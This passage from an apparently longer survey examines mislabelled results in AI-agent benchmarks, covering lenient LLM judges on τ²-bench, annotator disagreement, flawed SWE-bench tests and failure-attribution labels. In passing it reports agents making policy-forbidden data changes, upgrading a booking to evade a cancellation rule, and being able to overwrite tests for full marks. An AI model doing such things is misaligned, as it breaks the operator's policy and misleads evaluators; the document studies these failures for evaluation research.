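| LLM judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 92% |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 88% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 50% |

The 39.9% that Im calls a false-pass rate is a share of all runs, since the wrong passes and wrong fails add up to one minus the agreement. People labelled about 43% of tasks as failed, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures, as the last column shows. Native scoring also looks worse when measured this way, because it failed about one in five of the tasks that people considered correctly handled.

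Missing information does not explain the judge's leniency. Adding the policy document changed little, and so did replacing the shortened versions of long conversations with the full text.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on the 120 labelled runs. Without the policy, it matched the human task labels 73.7% of the time, and its errors were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails. Adding the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. It failed 51 of the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data, but also 40 of the 55 runs that people had labelled correct on all three questions.

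### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the study's runs, the agent made a change that the policy did not allow. The LLM judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. When given the full conversations, it passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it. Native scoring and the write check failed all 11.

The write check's perfect score follows from how the 11 runs were defined. A run counted as one of the 11 if people labelled the agent's decision as wrong and the agent made a change that was not in the answer key. The write check looks for such changes, so it could not have missed any of these runs.

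A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which people labelled the decision about changing the data as wrong. The write check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden changes and 13 runs in which the agent never made a necessary change. Native scoring caught 40, and each version of the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught between six and nine. In 25 of the 29 runs that the write check missed, the key required a change and the agent made one, but its content or timing was wrong.

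Unlike the write check's success, the judge's failures do not follow from the definition. But eleven runs is a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, passing 11 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

### The two people behind the reference labels

One of the two annotators was Im, who designed the study and the write check. The other was a product manager at the same company who had no part in the design. Hiding the evaluators' verdicts prevented the annotators from copying them, but Im still knew what the study was testing for. The guideline, first drafted with help from the language model Claude, also had annotators judge whether a change was warranted, which is close to the question behind the write check.

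The annotators first worked separately, with these results:

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Runs in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 19 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 | 42 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 | 31 |
| Commitment correctness | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 | 30 |

Between the two rounds on policy compliance, the annotators met to align their criteria, following a procedure Im had set in advance. They agreed to judge only the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected itself now counted as compliant. Both then relabelled all 120 runs independently.

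This made agreement easier partly by changing the question annotators were answering. The published statistics imply that the number of "violation" labels fell from at least 102 out of 240 to 57. With most runs now marked compliant, expected chance agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.63, so kappa stayed almost the same while AC1 nearly doubled. Anyone who saw only the AC1 values would think the meeting had largely solved the problem.

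The second-round figures also let us reconstruct each annotator's count. One marked 20 violations and the other 37, but they agreed on only 13. When one of them marked a violation, the other agreed 46% of the time.

After the second round, 62 of the 120 runs still had at least one disputed label. The two annotators, who were the author and a colleague, settled all 80 disputed labels in a meeting and wrote down their reasons. The final reference labels contain 37 policy violations. The annotators had independently agreed on 13 of these, so the other 24, nearly two thirds, must have come from the meeting.

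The meeting also produced a new rule for customers who confirm a request and then leave before the agent carries it out. This rule decided the commitment label in seven runs. The rule may be sensible, but the annotators did not have it when they first labelled those runs.

### What an uncertain reference can support

On policy compliance, none of the four evaluators did better than a rule that always answers "compliant". After weighting, that rule matched the human labels on 68.8% of runs, while the evaluators scored between 59.5% and 67.2%. The study does not establish that the evaluators are unable to recognise violations.

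The reference labels are very uncertain. An evaluator that detected violations perfectly would still lose points wherever the adjudication meeting had produced the wrong label.

A second problem is that each evaluator gave only one verdict per run, and nobody asked the LLM judges specifically about policy. In 28 of the 120 runs, the final human labels mark the agent as compliant with the policy but wrong on the task or the commitment. An evaluator that passed exactly the 55 fully correct runs would fail these 28, which would count as errors about policy. It would match the policy labels on only 92 of the 120 runs, or 77%. A rule that always answers "compliant" would match on 69%, so even an excellent evaluator has little room to outperform it.

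Im tested how much the adjudicated labels mattered by repeating the analysis without them. This left 101 runs for task correctness, 89 for policy compliance and 90 for commitment correctness. Native scoring still matched people more often than the LLM judge did, by 27.9 percentage points on task correctness and 21.8 on commitment correctness. Ten of the 11 forbidden changes remained, which means the colleague had independently labelled those decisions as wrong, and the judge passed all ten.

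On policy compliance, however, the order of the evaluators changed. The remaining 89 runs contain only 13 violations, too few to rank the evaluators, so Im makes no claim about which is best on this question.

This check removes the effect of the adjudication meeting, but not of assumptions that the annotators shared from the start. It also favours clear cases, because it drops the disputed runs. There is still strong evidence that the GPT-4.1 mini judge is too lenient. Native scoring and human annotation are quite different methods, but both found failures in more than 40% of runs, compared with about 4% for the judge. Only very large errors in the human labels could account for that gap.

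An imperfect reference can also help validate a measure that eventually replaces it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which at first seemed credible because it roughly matched people's sense of heat. It then proved more consistent than that sense and fitted better with other observations, such as melting points. Automatic checks of agents could improve on human labels in the same way, but they would need support from other evidence.

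### Separate questions and fallible answer keys

A benchmark that makes claims about both success and policy compliance needs a label for each, and an evaluator should give a verdict on each. But labels with different names may still measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske point out that measures meant to capture different things should not agree too closely. In the τ²-bench study, the final labels for task and commitment are the same on at least 95 of the 120 runs (79%). The two annotators agreed about as often on either question. The study therefore gives better grounds for separating policy compliance from the other two labels than for separating task from commitment.

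Even "policy compliance" can cover two constructs, reaching a permitted final state and making the checks the policy requires. An agent can reach a permitted state by luck without making those checks, for example by trusting a customer who truthfully claims to have booked this morning. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a latent failure in *Near-Miss*. They converted the airline policy into code that shows which facts an agent must look up before each change, then searched the runs for those lookups. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data reached the correct final state without a required check. The end-of-conversation rule that Im and the second annotator adopted would label such runs compliant.

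*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes in successful runs instead of whole runs. A standard agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of these changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. An airline worried about dishonest customers needs these figures more than the success rate.

Labels for conduct can be invalid too. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automatic evaluator took points off a successful airline run partly because the agent cancelled a booking without reopening it to confirm the change, a step that came from a plan the evaluator had predicted. If the airline's policy doesn't require that step, the deduction measures departure from the predicted plan rather than from the policy.

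Answer keys also contain errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 24 of its 50 airline tasks have known problems. Some keys require cancellations that the policy forbids. Princeton now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results, and *SABER* (2025) released a corrected version of the benchmark. The count does not apply to τ²-bench, but its keys could contain similar errors. In Im's study, native scoring and the write check depend on the same key, so if the key is wrong about whether a change was allowed, both could give the same wrong result, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

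Sometimes it is unclear whether the answer key or its critic is wrong. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The run received full credit, although *Soteria* considers the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. τ²-bench's own scoring compares the final database with the key, so an upgrade missing from the key would normally cause a mismatch. The key may therefore include the upgrade, in which case its author and *Soteria* read the policy differently.

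## How wrong labels change scores and rankings

How much a wrong label distorts a benchmark's score depends on the direction of the error. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true successes that get the label "success", and specificity (Sp) is the share of true failures that get the label "failure". Suppose an agent really succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks. Its recorded successes are the true successes with correct labels, p·Se, plus the failures that slip through, (1 − p)(1 − Sp):

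observed score = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

With Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, an agent that always succeeds scores 90% and one that always fails scores 20%. Two agents that really succeed on 60% and 50% of tasks score 62% and 55%, so a lead of ten points shrinks to seven. Subtracting one agent's formula from the other's gives the general rule. If Se and Sp are the same for both agents, everything that does not depend on *p* cancels, which leaves

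observed gap = true gap × (Se + Sp − 1)

The agents stay in the same order as long as this factor is positive. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. At a factor of 0.7, a benchmark needs about twice as many tasks (1/0.7²) to detect the same true difference. The weighted figures from Im's τ²-bench study imply a factor of about 0.64 for native scoring and 0.05 for the GPT-4.1 mini judge. With that judge, a true lead of ten points would appear as half a point.

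### When errors differ between agents

Labelling errors can reverse a ranking when they affect one agent more than another. Suppose agent A correctly solves 60% of tasks and agent B 55%. A often solves tasks in ways the test writer did not expect, so the tests reject 20% of its correct solutions but only 5% of B's. The tests also accept 5% of each agent's incorrect solutions. A scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50%, while B scores 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 54.5%.

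Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the check only tests whether the database stayed the same. An agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%, while one that returns only empty responses scores 38%. If leaving the customer without an answer counts as failure, this second agent's true success rate is zero and its score equals 1 − Sp. The check catches many more of a normal agent's failures, because a normal agent usually changes the database.

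The paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability that the task targets, and a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven the second. Some of the effects were large:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
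| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated LLM judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

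The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain from the flaw, not how much ordinary agents gained. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from results of real systems.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests coding agents on real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and the text of an issue and writes a code change (patch). Hidden tests then determine whether the patch passes. The developers who originally fixed the issue wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work.

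OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or more removed the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

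In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of this set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
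|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One issue is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails.

OpenAI audited only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be flawed. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks weren't a random sample. If the auditors were right about those 82, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, and the share could be higher because the other 362 may contain flaws too. The selection was also likely to miss tasks whose tests are too lenient, because a model passes them easily.

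Even this lower bound exceeds the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". Two weeks after the audit, the AI evaluator METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study in which project maintainers reviewed agents' patches. For its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, partly because people had screened the benchmark for unfair tests.

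### Why errors gather where strong models fail

An agent's recorded failures consist of rejected successes, p(1 − Se), and true failures, (1 − p)Sp. As agents improve, true failures become rare but flawed tests keep rejecting correct work, so rejected successes make up a larger share of recorded failures. The table shows this for Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95.

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
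|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 45% | 14% |
| 80% | 69% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% | 75% |

The tests are equally good in every row. A benchmark can therefore work well for weak agents but provide little information about strong ones, because the strong agents' remaining failures are mostly mistakes in the benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found the same pattern across all 500 tasks. They had two LLM judges read each task's issue and tests, without any agent's solution, and flagged the task if both judges thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This flagged 23% of all tasks, including 85% of those that none of the 30 best submissions solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of these submissions solved. On tasks whose status was already known, the judges caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. But these were clear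 cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

A judge might flag a test as unfair only because the task is hard. To check this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, as a comparison. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% passed the looser versions.

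If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. That is an upper bound, because some of the loosened tests now accept wrong patches. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not a fully independent check.

### Why three reviewers missed the flaws

In 2024, three developers had looked at each of the 82 tasks, and none of them rated a problem as serious. They may have missed the same problems because all were Python developers who had passed the same onboarding tests, and they did not necessarily know the projects. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It reused human annotations from SWE-bench and a multilingual counterpart and kept only tasks on which all annotators agreed, but annotation errors remained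 and had to be removed by hand.

Independent mistakes by the reviewers could also explain the 82 tasks, though. The screening removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were flawed and each reviewer independently caught 60% of flawed tasks, all three would miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, and about 80 flawed tasks would survive. OpenAI thought the filter had probably removed some good tasks too. If so, a somewhat lower detection rate would explain this number. The 82 tasks are therefore weak evidence of correlated errors.

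The criterion may also have changed. The 2024 screening kept tasks rated 1, meaning they had a minor problem, and the 2026 reviewers may have considered some of these problems serious. Under Aggarwal and Hu's strict standard, a task is flawed if even one test rejects one reasonable fix, even if most developers would write what the test expects. Their judges flagged four of 94 supposedly good tasks on these grounds, although nearly every top agent passes them.

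Finally, some flaws are easier to see when a correct solution fails. In August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so there were few alternative solutions to learn from, whereas the 2026 audit followed 64 runs per task. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged many tasks without seeing any agent's work. The missing function name in the diagram task is also clear from the issue and the tests alone. If new reviewers relabelled the 82 tasks under the 2024 guideline, again without model solutions, their labels would help separate these explanations.

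### Lenient tests and the leaderboard

Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had recorded as successes. Nearly half of these errors came from the program that reads the test logs rather than from the tests. Correcting all the errors changed the rank of 11 leaderboard entries, or 24.4%. This figure is the source of the statement in Zhu and colleagues' checklist paper that 24% of the top 50 positions are wrong.

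A later project found many more errors. In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote tests for code that the original tests did not reach. It also invented plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that the top 30 agents had passed with, or 19.8%. All 30 agents changed rank. These were the top four:

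| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 |

This is a real case of unequal errors. If the stronger tests are right, the original ones passed 44% of TRAE's failures but only 35% of Live-SWE-agent's, enough to put the wrong agent first. The stronger tests also have flaws. In 53 tasks they initially required details of the reference fix, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Leaving those tasks as they were reduces the average drop from 14.6 to 11.2 points, and 25 agents still change rank.

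Errors from strict and lenient tests partly offset each other in an average score. According to Aggarwal and Hu, strict tests lowered the median top submission's score by at most nine points, while SWE-ABS found that lenient tests added nearly 15. The two leaderboards may not contain the same agents, so the difference is only a rough guide. The errors may not offset each other for a particular agent, so the ranking can be wrong even when the average is plausible.

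Alongside its audit, OpenAI reported a separate problem, training-data contamination. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks. A memorised fix that works is correctly labelled "success", but it is poor evidence that the agent could solve a new problem. Contamination also makes labelling errors unequal across models, because flawed tests reject fewer correct solutions from a model that has memorised what they require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the task did not mention.

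### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automated screening had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a repaired version in October in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For this version, 23 engineers checked the flags raised by automated audits. Aggarwal and Hu also applied their judges to SWE-bench Pro.

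| Review | Tasks with problems | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents with a researcher's final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, overly strict tests only | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The 66% is not comparable with the other figures because it includes 223 tasks in which Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests. They repaired or removed 141 tasks (19% of the benchmark) mainly because the tests required something the instructions did not state. They also rejected the automated flags on 45 tasks, so a flag alone does not show that a task is flawed.

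On the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 succeeds 99.4% of the time. Its lead may be slightly overstated. One of the audits looked for flawed tasks among the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so flaws that affected only other models were less likely to be fixed.

Two smaller audits started from randomly chosen tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviewed 100 tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, used an LLM judge to check runs on 30 tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Those rates would shrink every gap between agents to 67.5% of its true size and limit even a perfect agent to a score of 76%. Yet OpenAI reports that frontier models had reached 80.3%. Either the sample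 of 30 tasks overstated the errors, or the best models often guess or remember what the tests require.

Datacurve put the corresponding error rates for DeepSWE at 1.1% and 0.3%. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have ambiguous instructions, making it harder to tell which solutions are correct. But ambiguous instructions do not necessarily produce wrong labels. In the two tasks it examined in detail, every audited run passed the official tests.

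### Recorded failures of computer-use agents

Similar errors occur outside coding. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop agents had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of these labels wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of the 23 runs, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected it. In the other seven, the task was impossible, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

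| Benchmark | Recorded failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, so it is not 1 − Se, and its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. If an agent has 40 recorded successes in 100 runs, then at the audit's overall rates about six of its 60 failures would become successes and about three would be dropped because the task was broken. Its score would rise from 40% to about 48%. But Dong and colleagues did not examine any recorded successes, and errors among those could cancel or outweigh the increase. The samples are also too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate, since finding no errors in 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

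The audit's own labels are uncertain too. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, each annotator or group considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the recorded failures wrong. The two human groups agreed with each other moderately (kappa 0.59), but people and models agreed much less (0.19 to 0.32). Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

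## When more than one label is defensible

Calling a label wrong assumes that another label is right, and often one is. An annotator who overlooked the purchase date in the booking run made a mistake and would admit it on a second look. But suppose the airline's policy allows refunds "within a day" of purchase. One annotator reads this as 24 hours and another as the end of the next day. Both can study the run carefully, discuss it and still give different labels.

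### Three views of disagreement

Most agent benchmarks take the single-truth view, which holds that every item has one correct label and that annotators sometimes fail to find it. On this view, disagreement is noise, which researchers reduce through training, majority votes and adjudication.

Perspectivists treat some disagreement between annotators as information. The AI researchers Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in the 2010s that there is often no single correct label. Annotators may disagree because an item is vague, because the available labels overlap, or because someone was careless. In 2022, the computational linguist Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, to distinguish them from errors.

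*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators also disagree on questions that look factual. It describes an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that made it one. In an agent benchmark, annotators could similarly be less willing to answer yes to "Did the agent break the refund policy?" than to "Did the agent refund a ticket older than 24 hours?", even if the policy forbids such refunds.

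The best objection to the view that each item has one true label is that taking more care does not always make annotators agree more. If the question is underspecified, adjudication still produces one label, but another pair of equally careful adjudicators could have chosen a different one. A majority vote can also overrule the annotator who knows most, such as the only one who has worked at a refund desk.

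Perspectivism has the opposite weakness, because it offers no simple way to tell a defensible minority reading from a mistake. Researchers have long used agreement to detect careless annotators, but that check stops working once they treat disagreement as legitimate. Fleisig and colleagues mention, as one remedy, adding control items that no attentive annotator would dispute. For some labels, an authority outside the annotator pool can also settle the question. For example, an airline decides what its refund policy means, even when other readings are reasonable.

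Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive annotation guidelines. A prescriptive guideline sets one reading, which annotators apply even if they disagree with it, so disagreement between annotators suggests a mistake or a gap in the guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators use their own judgement, and their disagreement is part of the result. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose one aim and state it. A prescriptive guideline suits policy compliance, where the airline can decide what its policy means, and a descriptive one suits the question of whether the agent's apology was adequate.

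Prescriptive and descriptive labels both have drawbacks. A prescriptive guideline can impose a bad reading, and no set of rules covers every case. Im's two annotators, for example, had to invent a rule for customers who leave before the agent acts. Descriptive labels reflect only the views of the people who gave them.

### One decisive step

Researchers have used both kinds of guideline when asking annotators which step made an agent fail, so that question is a good one for testing these views.

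*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Each run has one label for its decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. In the booking run, reading the date correctly would have saved the booking, and so would rechecking the date before making the promise or before the cancellation. All three steps are therefore candidates, and the misreading gets the label because it came first.

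This rule leaves more to judgement than it seems to. Nobody reran the agents with the step corrected, so annotators had to imagine the result. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step, so an early mistake they could easily have recovered from can count as decisive. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the most severe mistakes, which need not be the earliest, and they concede that severity can be subjective.

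Three experts on AI agents divided the runs among themselves, so each run started with one person's label. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. The group discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's remaining labels. The best automatic method chose the same step as the final label in 14.2% of runs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason:

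- In nine runs, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own decisive mistake.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of these, an agent told another to click on a control that did not exist, and the second agent clicked on something unrelated.
- In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

In the first two groups, several labels are defensible. The third looks more like ordinary labelling error, which a single-truth approach could correct.

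GPT-5 matched the label on 53% of the 15 clear runs and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. GPT-4o's figures were 44% and 24%. Uncertain labels probably lower scores, but the review began with a comparison of models' answers with the labels, so runs that the models got "wrong" may have been more likely to look uncertain.

### Keeping three experts' labels

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a descriptive version of the task. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three hired experts marked every step of 289 failed runs as failure-inducing or not. For each flag, they also wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done. The guideline deliberately included no view of what a correct run looks like. The benchmark keeps all the flags and ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them.

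All three experts flagged 16.2% of the steps that anyone flagged, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, a given other expert had flagged it too 48% of the time. That is close to the 46% for policy violations in Im's study.

According to In and colleagues, this split shows that the cause of a failure depends on the observer's perspective. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they start writing code. Another analyst accepts code as a starting point and blames a different step. The two analysts have different standards, so rereading would not resolve their disagreement.

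However, the split does not show how common such cases are. Suppose that every step is objectively either faulty or sound, and that 16% are faulty. Three annotators who each catch 65% of the faulty steps and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, independently of one another, would produce a split of 16%, 28% and 56%. The same figures can therefore come from annotators making mistakes about steps that have one correct label, or from careful annotators with different perspectives.

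The experts' written reasons could help separate oversights from differences in standards. If the other experts read the reason for a lone flag and accepted it, they had probably overlooked something. If they understood the reason but held the agents to a different standard, both labels may be defensible.

### Is a many-answer format easier?

Language models do fairly well on MP-Bench, so In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on benchmarks such as Who&When came from the single-label format and not from a lack of ability.

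MP-Bench scores a model with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. The model produces a ranked list of steps. It earns more for a step that more experts flagged, and more for placing that step near the top. Dividing by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. These are scores for the top five steps, with credit proportional to the number of flags:

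| | Hand-built systems, 33 steps on average | Automatically built systems, 8 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The format is easier in that it accepts several answers and gives partial credit. Suppose all three experts flagged step 8, two flagged step 12 and one flagged step 20. A model that lists step 12 and then step 20, but misses step 8, scores 0.55. If step 8 were the only label, the same answer would score zero.

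Comparing the models with random rankings corrects for part of this advantage. Most models score clearly higher than the random rankings, so they do find steps that experts consider faulty. The exception is o3-mini, which does no better than random on the shorter runs under this version of the score.

Models beat a random ranking on MP-Bench, but this does not show why models did badly on Who&When. The two benchmarks differ in their runs, annotators and scoring, and the MP-Bench tests used newer models and combined three answers from each. A cleaner test of how much the label format matters would score the same model answers against both the experts' ranking and a single label for each run, then compare the results.

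Other changes have raised scores while keeping single labels. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guideline to the prompt. These changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Who&When's hand-built system from 6% to 24%.

Incomplete logs also make failures harder to locate. Who&When's logs record what each agent produced but not everything it was given. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably locate the failure from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. An LLM-based method tested on their own benchmark, TraceElephant, found the labelled step in 17% of runs when it saw only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also saw the inputs and the system's configuration. The single-label format may well have lowered earlier scores, but the evidence does not establish that it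 was the main reason they were low.

### The effect of the guideline

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, each with a single agreed label. Before the annotators discussed their labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Two people rarely choose the same step by chance when a run has dozens of steps, so an alpha of 0.64 means annotators chose the same step roughly two thirds of the time, assuming only exact matches counted. Chen and colleagues divided the runs among three annotators and do not report how many runs had more than one independent label, so the precision of this figure is unknown.

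TraceElephant labels the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account, whereas Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The correct label is the checker's step in TraceElephant, because the run was recoverable until then, but the invented fact in Who&When. A model that gave the same sensible answer on both benchmarks would be marked wrong on one of them.

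Agreement can be higher when annotators share a narrow rule. *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had annotators of the SymFail dataset practise on common examples before labelling the earliest point in a run where someone could usefully intervene. *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, briefed annotators on the difference between the first causal mistake and later symptoms. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, asked annotators for the earliest decisive error and gave a worked example.

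| Benchmark | What annotators looked for | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| MP-Bench | Every failure-inducing step, by their own standards | All three flagged 16% of the steps that anyone flagged |
| TraceElephant | Step at which failure becomes inevitable | Alpha 0.64 |
| SymFail | Earliest point for a useful intervention | All three chose the same point in 74% of runs |
| TrajAudit | Earliest decisive error | Kappa 0.78 |
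| CUADebug | Earliest causal mistake | 85.8% exact agreement |

SymFail's figure is a share of runs, while MP-Bench's is a share of flagged steps. Counted MP-Bench's way, 57% of the points chosen by any SymFail annotator were chosen by all three, which is still far above MP-Bench's 16%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks and systems differ and it is easier to agree on one point than on a judgement of every step. But it suggests that much of the disagreement in MP-Bench comes from how open-ended its question is.

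Annotators who share a rule can still disagree. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long runs, the two labels in 185 pairs marked different steps as the root cause. In only 31 of these pairs were the labels within five steps of each other. The benchmark has only one human label for 747 of its 1,041 runs.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.674 for one set of runs, but that figure excludes every run on which no two of the three annotators agreed. Those runs are the most likely to have several defensible labels.

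### Planting the mistake

Researchers can avoid the judgement by inserting an error at a known step and using that step as the label. The label then correctly records where they inserted the error, but a high score may no longer measure the ability to find mistakes.

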